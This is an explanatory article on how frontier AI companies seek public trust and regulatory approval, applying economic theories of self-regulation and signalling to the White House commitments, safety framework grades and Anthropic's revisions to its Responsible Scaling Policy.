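# How frontier AI companies seek public trust and regulatory approval

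## What public trust and regulatory approval are, and how a company can seek them

Frontier AI companies, or frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their leaders describe the technology as dangerous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same companies need customers to use their systems, voters to tolerate them and governments to allow the work to continue. Safety messaging is what a company tells these outsiders about the dangers of its technology and how carefully it handles them.

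A frontier developer is under pressure from competitors, investors and staff. Competitors bring out new models every few months, so a product held back half a year for extra tests can be out of date when it is released. Investors pay for chips and data centres long before sales cover the bill. Because private firms lead the field, commercial incentives will strongly influence how AI capabilities develop and spread, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank on national security. Staff have power too, since skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed, and nearly all the staff threatened to go. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back.

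Governments are customers as well as regulators. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites US military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The public mostly acts indirectly, by buying or refusing a product and by voting for lawmakers.

### Trust, trustworthiness and permission

The usual definition of trust comes from a 1995 paper by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) restates it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can oversee it. The last condition suits AI well because hardly anyone who uses a chatbot can inspect the system or the company behind it.

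Public trust in an AI company is people's willingness to rely on it to act responsibly. Trustworthiness is whether the company actually does what it says it will, and a company can have either without the other. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and placed their savings with him. Her aim is "more trust in the trustworthy" and none in anyone else. In a lecture for Gresham College, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds that nobody can obtain trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it. Misplaced trust does no good to those who give it, but it can be quite valuable to whoever is duping them. A company can therefore profit from trust it doesn't deserve as well as trust it does, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference for years.

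*Conditional Values* (2026), a review of research on attitudes to AI, distinguishes between trust in a system's competence, in technology companies, in regulators and in scientific experts. It cites work by Molina and Sundar, who found that distrust of humans can, under some conditions, raise trust in AI. A survey answer about "trust in AI" is therefore poor evidence about trust in any one developer.

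Regulatory approval can mean a government's formal clearance or, in a weaker sense, the absence of hostile rules. To get formal clearance, a drug company has to show American officials that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the officials can refuse. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) note that a vaccine maker profits only after the authorities approve its product, while the winner of a race to build AI can usually deploy it without approval.

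To win clearance, a company gives evidence to an official who applies a standard. To keep tolerance, it needs enough legislators to remain content with the existing law. Public trust helps with this because legislators pay attention to voters. The company's relations with ministries or a president also matter, and these don't always match its standing with the public.

### What a company can do

The acts open to a frontier developer differ in their audience, in their price and in how easily an outsider can check them.

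| Act | Main audience | What it costs the company | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise restraint, in a voluntary commitment that no law enforces or in a safety framework (a published policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do on finding them) | Governments that are considering a law; staff | Little, until the promise stands in the way of a release | Whether conduct matches the words, if the words are precise |
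| Disclose test results and incidents, for instance in a system card, the report that comes out with a model | Researchers, journalists, business customers, regulators | Bad publicity; some help to rivals | The text, though seldom the tests behind it |
| Admit outside evaluators, in the closest form as embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Regulators and experts | Exposure of faults and secrets | The findings, if the evaluators are free to publish |
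| Withhold a model, or choose restricted release to selected users | Governments, above all security agencies | Lost sales | That the model is missing from the market; the reason is harder |
| Support, oppose or rewrite a law | Legislators | Lobbyists now, compliance later | Public letters and testimony; much less of the private talk |
| Fund election campaigns | Candidates, including those it does not fund | Money | Spending, where the law requires disclosure |

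A company can also call on governments or rivals to adopt pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Making this call requires almost no sacrifice, though acting on it might require a great deal.

A company can't choose who hears its public statements, and different audiences may interpret them differently. If a firm announces that a model is too dangerous for general release, a regulator may take this as a sign of caution, a customer as a sign that the product is very good, and an investor as both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned of this problem in an October 2023 brief on AI. Signals are noisy, companies may think about their costs differently from governments, and officials who lack context can misread them. Still, there is demand for clear signals. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development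 and Deployment*, Brundage lists those who would gain if a developer could prove that its systems were no significant danger to others. Developers want trust, governments want citizens to trust the services they use, and competitors want to know that they needn't cut corners to keep up.

Three selfish reasons from economics, and a fourth, sincere one, could explain why a profit-seeking firm would hold back or ask for rules.

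### Heading off a stricter law

Forestalling means restraining oneself a little in order to head off a stricter law. (Economists call it preemption. American lawyers use that word for a federal override, a national law that cancels state laws on the same matter.)

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) treated politics as a market that consumers can enter by spending time and money organising and lobbying for a law. An ordinary monopolist deters new competitors by threatening their profits, but the firms in this theory deter campaigners by cleaning up enough that they are already fairly well off and a campaign is no longer worth the effort. To test this, the researchers used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals where the threat rose. The proxy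 is loose, because members of conservation groups are also customers and neighbours, and firms may have been trying to satisfy them as well as to avoid a law.

Suppose, for illustration, that a law would cost each firm in an industry 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so each firm's expected cost is 40. If all the firms join a safety programme that costs each of them 15 and cuts the chance of the law to 10%, each firm's expected cost falls to 25, made up of 15 for the programme and 10 for the law. The programme saves each firm an expected 15, even if it does nothing for safety.

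A firm that acts alone does badly. If its effort also costs 15 but lowers the chance of the law only to 35%, its expected total cost is 50, which is worse than doing nothing. In a joint programme, each firm has a reason to drop out and let the others pay. If one firm leaves and the chance of the law rises from 10% to 15%, that firm pays nothing for the programme and expects to lose 15, against 25 if it had stayed. Forestalling a law therefore works best where the industry is small or has some control over its members. This is consistent with the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, which found that modest voluntary programmes reduced the demand for strict rules most when every company joined.

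In the example, each firm spends 15 to lower the chance of a law by 30 percentage points. Whether this leaves the public worse off depends on how much protection that spending provides. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, found that it also depends on whether a regulator is active. Their model has firms, activists who can start a boycott, and a government. Without an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps the activists and hurts the firms. With an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to avoid regulation, and the effects are reversed. Self-regulation in this model saves the state administrative costs but also causes delay. For frontier AI, the delay probably matters more than the savings, because the systems a law would cover grow more capable in the meantime.

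### Burdening rivals, and capture

A firm may also want a law because it would raise competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors go under. Raising rivals' costs is safer because the large firm doesn't need to lose money first or have large cash reserves. The firm also gains even if the rivals survive, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price rises at once. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

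They also worked out when the move pays. Take a dominant firm with market share σ, surrounded by many small rivals. If a rule raises the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) by ΔMC, and the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the market price rises by

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η)]

where ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price goes up and η how sharply the rivals change their supply. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. With invented values of σ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and η = 1, the bracket equals 2 and the price goes up by half of the rivals' extra cost. A rule that adds 10 to each unit the rivals make then raises the price by 5. If it adds only 2 to the dominant firm's average cost, that firm is 3 better off on every unit, and consumers pay for it.

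This theory deals with costs that grow with output, as did most early work on the subject, according to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*. Safety rules for AI tend to impose fixed costs instead. A team that writes a safety framework and files reports costs about the same whether the company has a hundred thousand users or a hundred million. To use invented figures again, compliance that costs $5 million a year would take 10% of revenue at a start-up with revenue of $50 million, but 0.05% at a company with revenue of $10 billion. Costs of this kind can drive small firms out or keep new ones from starting. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two cases from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies handle the expense of proving a medicine safe far better than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, which Congress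 wrote to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argues that a rule can do good on balance and still have this effect.

If the law covers only companies with revenue above 200 million dollars, the start-up pays nothing and the giant still pays 0.05% of its revenue. This makes the charge that big firms want the law in order to crush small ones much weaker. But a company just below the threshold has a reason to stay there, since crossing it would cost 5 million dollars. The law can also cost some large companies more than others. One that already tests its models and publishes the results has little left to do to comply, while a large rival that has done neither faces the whole expense. Because frontier AI is a contest among a handful of very large firms, a safety law is likelier to raise a rival's costs in this way than by burdening start-ups.

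The broadest form of the suspicion goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. He argued that control over entry is worth more than cash to an industry with political power, because cash would attract newcomers to share it, while control over entry keeps them out. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. His most detailed case was the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers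 had more trucks and where the railways' average haul was long enough that trucks were little threat to them. Limits were also looser where the roads were good, as one would expect if states were acting in the public interest.

Stigler argues that voters put up with such rules because fighting each one isn't worth it to any single voter. Voters leave the details to representatives, and an industry with a lot at stake follows them more closely than voters do. Rules then come to serve the regulated companies rather than the public, which is called regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

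An anniversary essay in ProMarket, published by the Chicago research centre named after Stigler, lists five weaknesses in his article, the first being that its most famous sentence claims too much. Stigler himself allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. He also noted limits, one of which is that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. When the government shared out rights to import oil in 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. The revenue threshold favours small firms in a similar way. In AI, Stigler's theory would best fit a rule that requires a licence to train a large model. A duty to publish test results gives a company far less power over who may enter the market.

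### Acts that a careless firm would not copy

Careful companies have trouble showing that they are careful, because careless ones say the same thing and benefit when outsiders cannot tell them apart. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied the same problem among job applicants, whose ability an employer cannot see before hiring them. Education can reveal that ability, even if it teaches nothing, provided that able people need less effort and money to get it than others do. If everyone needed the same effort and money, everyone would get the same amount of education and the employer would learn nothing from it.

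In Spence's example, half of the applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the other, more able half are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less able 1 and the more able 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2 units, only the more able find it worth reaching, so the employer pays all applicants what they are worth. But signaling is wasteful here because it leaves every applicant worse off. Without it, each would earn the average, 1.5. The less able now earn 1, and the more able earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education.

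A costly signal is an act that is believable because a company without the claimed quality would find it too expensive. In a hypothetical case, outside inspection costs a careful firm 10, mostly in staff time, and a careless firm 60, because inspectors will find faults that it must repair or explain. Admitting inspectors earns a firm trust worth 30. The careful firm therefore gains 20 by admitting them, while the careless firm would lose 30 and refuses. Observers can then tell which firm is careful by whether it admits inspectors.

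The arrangement can easily stop separating careful firms from careless ones. If the company picks friendly inspectors or limits what they may see, the careless firm's cost may drop from 60 to 20, and it will invite them too. If trust is worth 70, perhaps because a large government contract depends on it, the careless firm also gains 10 by submitting to the full inspection and paying for the repairs. This is good for safety, but outsiders can no longer tell which firm would have been careful without the reward.

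Patell and Guest describe two versions of this problem. They write about how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the same reasoning applies to companies. The power shift problem is that if the future gain is large enough, an aggressive actor will behave well until it has secured that gain and then stop. The type shift problem is that an actor can change after sending an honest signal, because new leaders arrive or the old ones come to want different things. The signal then stops being informative. A company that replaces its board or takes on new investors raises the same doubt.

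CSET sorts costly signals by when the company bears the cost. A public commitment to test models ties the company's hands, since it costs something only if the company breaks it. Money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost, paid at the start. Long-running verification is an instalment cost, spread over time. Research into models whose workings people can understand is a reducible cost, which the company pays early and can earn back. Most safety promises by AI companies tie hands, and their strength depends on customers or others noticing a breach and penalising the company for it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that arrangements inside the company are even weaker signals, because managers can scale them back with little outside visibility. It proposes independent certification, in which someone other than the company would make the judgement.

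### A danger that no firm can deal with alone

The leaders of a frontier developer may sincerely believe what they say about the danger and still race. Han and colleagues modeled how this can happen. Two firms compete over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a firm can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. A firm that always skips them risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the average payoff per round to the firm named on the left. It assumes that the reckless firm moves one and a half times as fast and runs a 60% risk of disaster.

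| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm takes precautions** | 51 | 1 |
| **Firm skips them** | 61 | 31 |

A firm does better by skipping the precautions, whatever its rival does. So both firms skip them and get 31 each, when they could have had 51 each by taking them. A firm that slowed down alone because it feared the disaster would get 1.

The dilemma arises only in a middle range of risk. At the same speed, if the chance of disaster is below about 33%, recklessness benefits both the single firm and the pair, and Han and colleagues treat it as useful innovation. Above about 78%, firms take care of their own accord. Between those points, firms end up in a race that leaves them all worse off, because firms in the model copy whoever is doing well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "race to the top" in which rivals copy a careful company,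 but in the middle range of this model they copy the reckless one unless something makes care more rewarding.

A company can back a safety commitment with a penalty for breaking it. In a model by Han and colleagues, each firm can offer to sign a safety pledge, which takes effect only if both sign. If a signer breaks the pledge, either the other firm, at some loss to itself, or an outside institution slows it down. A firm that refuses to sign may take risks without punishment. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy was to sign, keep the pledge, punish signers that broke it, and race against any firm that wouldn't sign. Unsafe conduct was less common there than under punishment without pledges. Where the risk was low, firms that openly refused to sign did well, while penalizing all risk-taking suppressed innovation that the model counts as beneficial. When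 penalties were weak, some firms signed the pledge and took risks anyway.

This result comes from a theoretical model with two players and assumed numbers. The model also assumes, importantly for AI, that a disaster ruins only the firm that took the risk and hurts nobody outside the race, so "collectively preferred" means preferred by the racers. If an accident could harm millions of bystanders, recklessness would be welcome in far fewer cases, and letting firms refuse the pledge would look much less harmless. The importance of the penalty does carry over to AI. The safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had no sanction attached, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concludes that such promises need clear definitions and public verification to influence conduct.

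The model also implies that a sincerely worried firm caught in a race will say it would slow down if the others did, and will ask for a rule that binds everyone. But a firm that is only pretending to be worried can say the same, knowing that the others won't agree.

### What to ask of each case

A single act can serve all four motives. A company that backs a disclosure law may hope to avoid a licensing law, know that disclosure will be painful for a rival, want to show that it has nothing to hide, and honestly fear a catastrophe. Since outsiders can't observe motives directly, it is more useful to ask four questions about the company's record than to guess at its motives.

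1. What exactly did the company promise? "We will test for dangerous capabilities" is compatible with almost any conduct. A named test, a threshold and a stated consequence are not.
2. What did it cost? The figure that matters is the gap between the cost to this company and the cost to a careless one, set against what the company stood to gain. A delayed release means little if the model wasn't ready to sell.
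3. Who could check? An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can silence is a much weaker check than one who may publish bad news.
4. What followed? The telling moment comes when a promise starts to cost sales, or when a government offers to turn it into law. A firm that was forestalling will lose interest in restraint once the threat of a stricter law has passed, and a firm that said it would accept binding rules if they covered its rivals too can be held to that when such a bill appears. Timing alone proves little here, because bills die for many reasons, and a law that fails after an industry makes a promise might have failed anyway.

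## Voluntary safety promises and how they were kept

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about dangers with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

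The first seven companies gave up little by signing. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so it didn't apply to GPT-4, Claude 2 or any other model then on sale. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. The signatories intended to keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The administration could announce action within months and without a vote in Congress. The companies could show good intentions publicly at the White House and kept the right to judge for themselves whether they had complied. If they also hoped to forestall binding rules, it didn't work for long, because President Biden issued an executive order with mandatory requirements that October. The next administration rescinded the order, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

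In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This time the signatories included xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. The most concrete promise was to develop a safety framework for severe risks. Governments got companies from rival countries to agree to one text, and each company could choose its own danger thresholds.

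### Scoring the White House commitments

Judging whether the companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House requires first deciding what would count as keeping them. In the seventh commitment, for instance, they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to protecting children. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper by four researchers published in August 2025, divides the eight commitments into 30 verbatim excerpts and turns each into a yes-or-no question. The seventh commitment became four questions, on safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. A company earned the point for safety teams only if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

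Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. Such ambiguity also leaves a company plenty of room to declare itself compliant.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. Nine companies scored between about 37% and 53%, and Apple scored 13%. The average score was 53%, but it varied greatly between commitments.

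| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 companies reported capabilities |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection earned the point for safety teams |
| Share information on dangers | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government |
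| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | The abstract and the detailed table differ over Palantir; at least ten companies scored zero |

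Every company reported its models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since a list of capabilities also serves as advertising. The companies did worse on promises that cost money or could reveal bad news. The score for securing model weights is harder to interpret, because a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. But each security point went to at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible.

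The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to produce evidence. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the White House wanted. They also scored generously. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Some companies judged themselves even more leniently. Meta maintained that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting.

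### What the companies mean by safety

Part of the difficulty is the word "safety". In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) coded the content and wording of 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven terms, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results. In these documents, the companies describe safety as the responsibility of many groups. OpenAI calls on policymakers and AI providers to work together, and Anthropic invites researchers and industry partners to help. Google sets rules for its users and expresses concern that they may trust a system too much.

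All of this concerns what people should do in future. De and colleagues distinguish it from accountability, the duty to explain and justify harm that has already happened, and found the companies much vaguer about accountability. Google advises governments to be cautious about liability for AI, saying the wrong rules "might place unfair blame" or stifle innovation. Anthropic wants regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Google also considers self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, the most effective approach in the vast majority of cases, though it concedes that leaving the most transformative uses of AI to companies would be undemocratic.

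The companies also treat safety as ongoing work. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and presented gradual release as the way to learn the rest. This is reasonable, since nobody can foresee everything that a hundred million users will try. But as the researchers point out, it also leaves room for failure, because an accident doesn't prove that the safety process failed if learning from accidents is part of that process. Anthropic compares testing AI with monitoring radiation at nuclear plants and flight-testing new aircraft, although in those industries a regulator can close the plant or ground the aircraft.

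The researchers began this interpretive study from the view that corporate talk about safety is a way of exercising power. One of them coded all the documents, using a codebook that two of them had developed together. They didn't compare AI companies with firms in other industries, whose websites may be just as vague about blame, or test how readers respond.

### Grading the safety frameworks

A safety framework should be harder to evade because the company sets its thresholds and responses in advance. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 weighted criteria. The graders worked at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in risk management. They took their criteria from a scheme that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped develop from practice in industries such as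 aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Comparing the companies with each other is fairer. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

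The gap was widest in governance, which covers who decides, who may object and who audits. The best practices combined would score 75% there, while the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks and airlines developed such arrangements long ago, so the immaturity of AI science doesn't excuse the low scores. It is a better excuse for the weak scores on risk analysis, where the best practices combined would reach only 39%.

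No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many wrote of "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk without a way to measure either, and used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development. Outsiders can't predict from such a framework what the company will do, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. However, the grades cover only what companies wrote, and a company may take more or less care than it promises.

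The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also assesses companies' conduct. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey, which five answered. It then asked seven outside experts to grade the companies. Five are academics who work on AI: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The other two are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the youth campaign group Encode.

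The 37 indicators covered six domains. Each expert graded domains within their own expertise on an absolute scale and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades, with 4.0 standing for an A and 2.0 for a C.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul in 2024 | Has a published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes |
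| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes, as Google | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes, as Zhipu | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

Two years after Seoul, Z.ai and Mistral had signed the commitments but still had not published a framework. No company got higher than a D+ on existential safety, meaning preparation for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

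The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed. Some of the graders are also campaigners, and companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company trying to build superintelligence could fairly object to that indicator, but it is one of ten in one domain and can't account for the low marks elsewhere.

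Anthropic received 80% in the White House study, 34% from SaferAI and a C+ from the institute. These scores don't show a decline, because the White House study gave a point for any adequate sign of activity, whereas SaferAI compared documents with the standards of mature industries. The rankings are more useful than the scores, and Anthropic came first or second every time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

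The institute's panel was especially harsh about promises to stop. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Outsiders can trace the retreat in Anthropic's own documents because the company made an unusually clear promise and kept a record of its revisions.

Anthropic (2023) adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy assigned each model an AI safety level, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It dealt with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths caused directly by a model. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below. Anthropic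 committed to stop scaling its models temporarily, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power had grown fourfold, and also every three months. The tests would have a sixfold safety margin, so that a model would fail them before it became dangerous. If a model set off a warning and the next level's protections against theft weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too strict. If the danger was real, training would resume only when the protections were in place. If the model had already become dangerous, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

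A footnote allowed Anthropic to move a model to a lower level if, for example, the world's defences against biological attack improved. Anthropic could not do so on the grounds that other companies' language models were equally dangerous, a rule it included to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was for an emergency in which an actor such as a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen the restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, and would explain its decision publicly as far as it could. For ordinary changes, Anthropic needed its board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

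The company promoted the promise to governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British proposals for such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's own policy.

Anthropic revised its scaling policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025, keeping the main promise but loosening many of the rules that supported it. It dropped the fixed sixfold margin and doubled the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the old timetable had made teams test often at the expense of testing well. A model that showed signs of self-copying would now get more tests instead of automatically needing stronger protections. The company stopped promising to define the tests for each new level before it reached the one below. It also stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic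 did tighten the policy by adding thresholds for models that could speed up AI research. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding standards, such as a strong argument that a model will not help even a state-backed team to cause a catastrophe, are among the industry recommendations. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them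 unilaterally".

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Han and colleagues modelled this racing problem. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Both were foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse. It withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up with rivals; by its own account, the situation in which it would have to pause alone "has not yet arisen".

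An appendix on competitors still contains some conditional promises. Most apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce in one year the AI progress that would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
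| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| A rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row, which doesn't appear in the appendix, covers the situation that the other three leave out and that Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 2 April, still contains the appendix.

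Anthropic (2026) offered more transparency and accountability in place of the old promise. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. It is also due to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must discuss that comparison in the report. If the comparison is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company will comment publicly on some reports. Anthropic is required to invite them only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out significant information.

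The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. They ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Defenders of the change reply that the company could always amend its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't follow. The 2023 text only partly supports this. It included a procedure for amendments, but ordinary commercial competition was far from enough to justify a substantial loosening. A rival's conduct could justify one only if that rival was about to cause a global catastrophe.

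The better argument for Anthropic's new policy is that one company can't make the industry safe by stopping, and can do more by publishing its risks, inviting outside criticism and spelling out what rules for everyone should contain. Critics answer that none of this forces Anthropic to make an expensive decision. The policy supports their point, because outside reviewers can publish a warning but the chief executive and another company officer normally decide whether to go ahead. Relying on disclosure instead of stopping may still be worthwhile if published warnings lead governments to act, which depends partly on whether Anthropic supports strict rules when legislators propose them.

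### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the conduct of rivals

Other leading developers have loosened their promises too. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements depending on how competitors behave. They judge that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has also backtracked. They write that for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

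Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has firmly promised to stop in a close race against a careless competitor. OpenAI starts with a requirement and may lower it if a rival is careless. Anthropic starts with no duty to delay and takes one on if its rivals are careful or far behind. The reviewers read Google DeepMind's promise as already so weak that a rival's conduct could hardly loosen it further.

The companies also differ in who would make the decision. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not establish which body, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. At both companies, the leaders responsible for competing would also judge whether competition justifies an exception.

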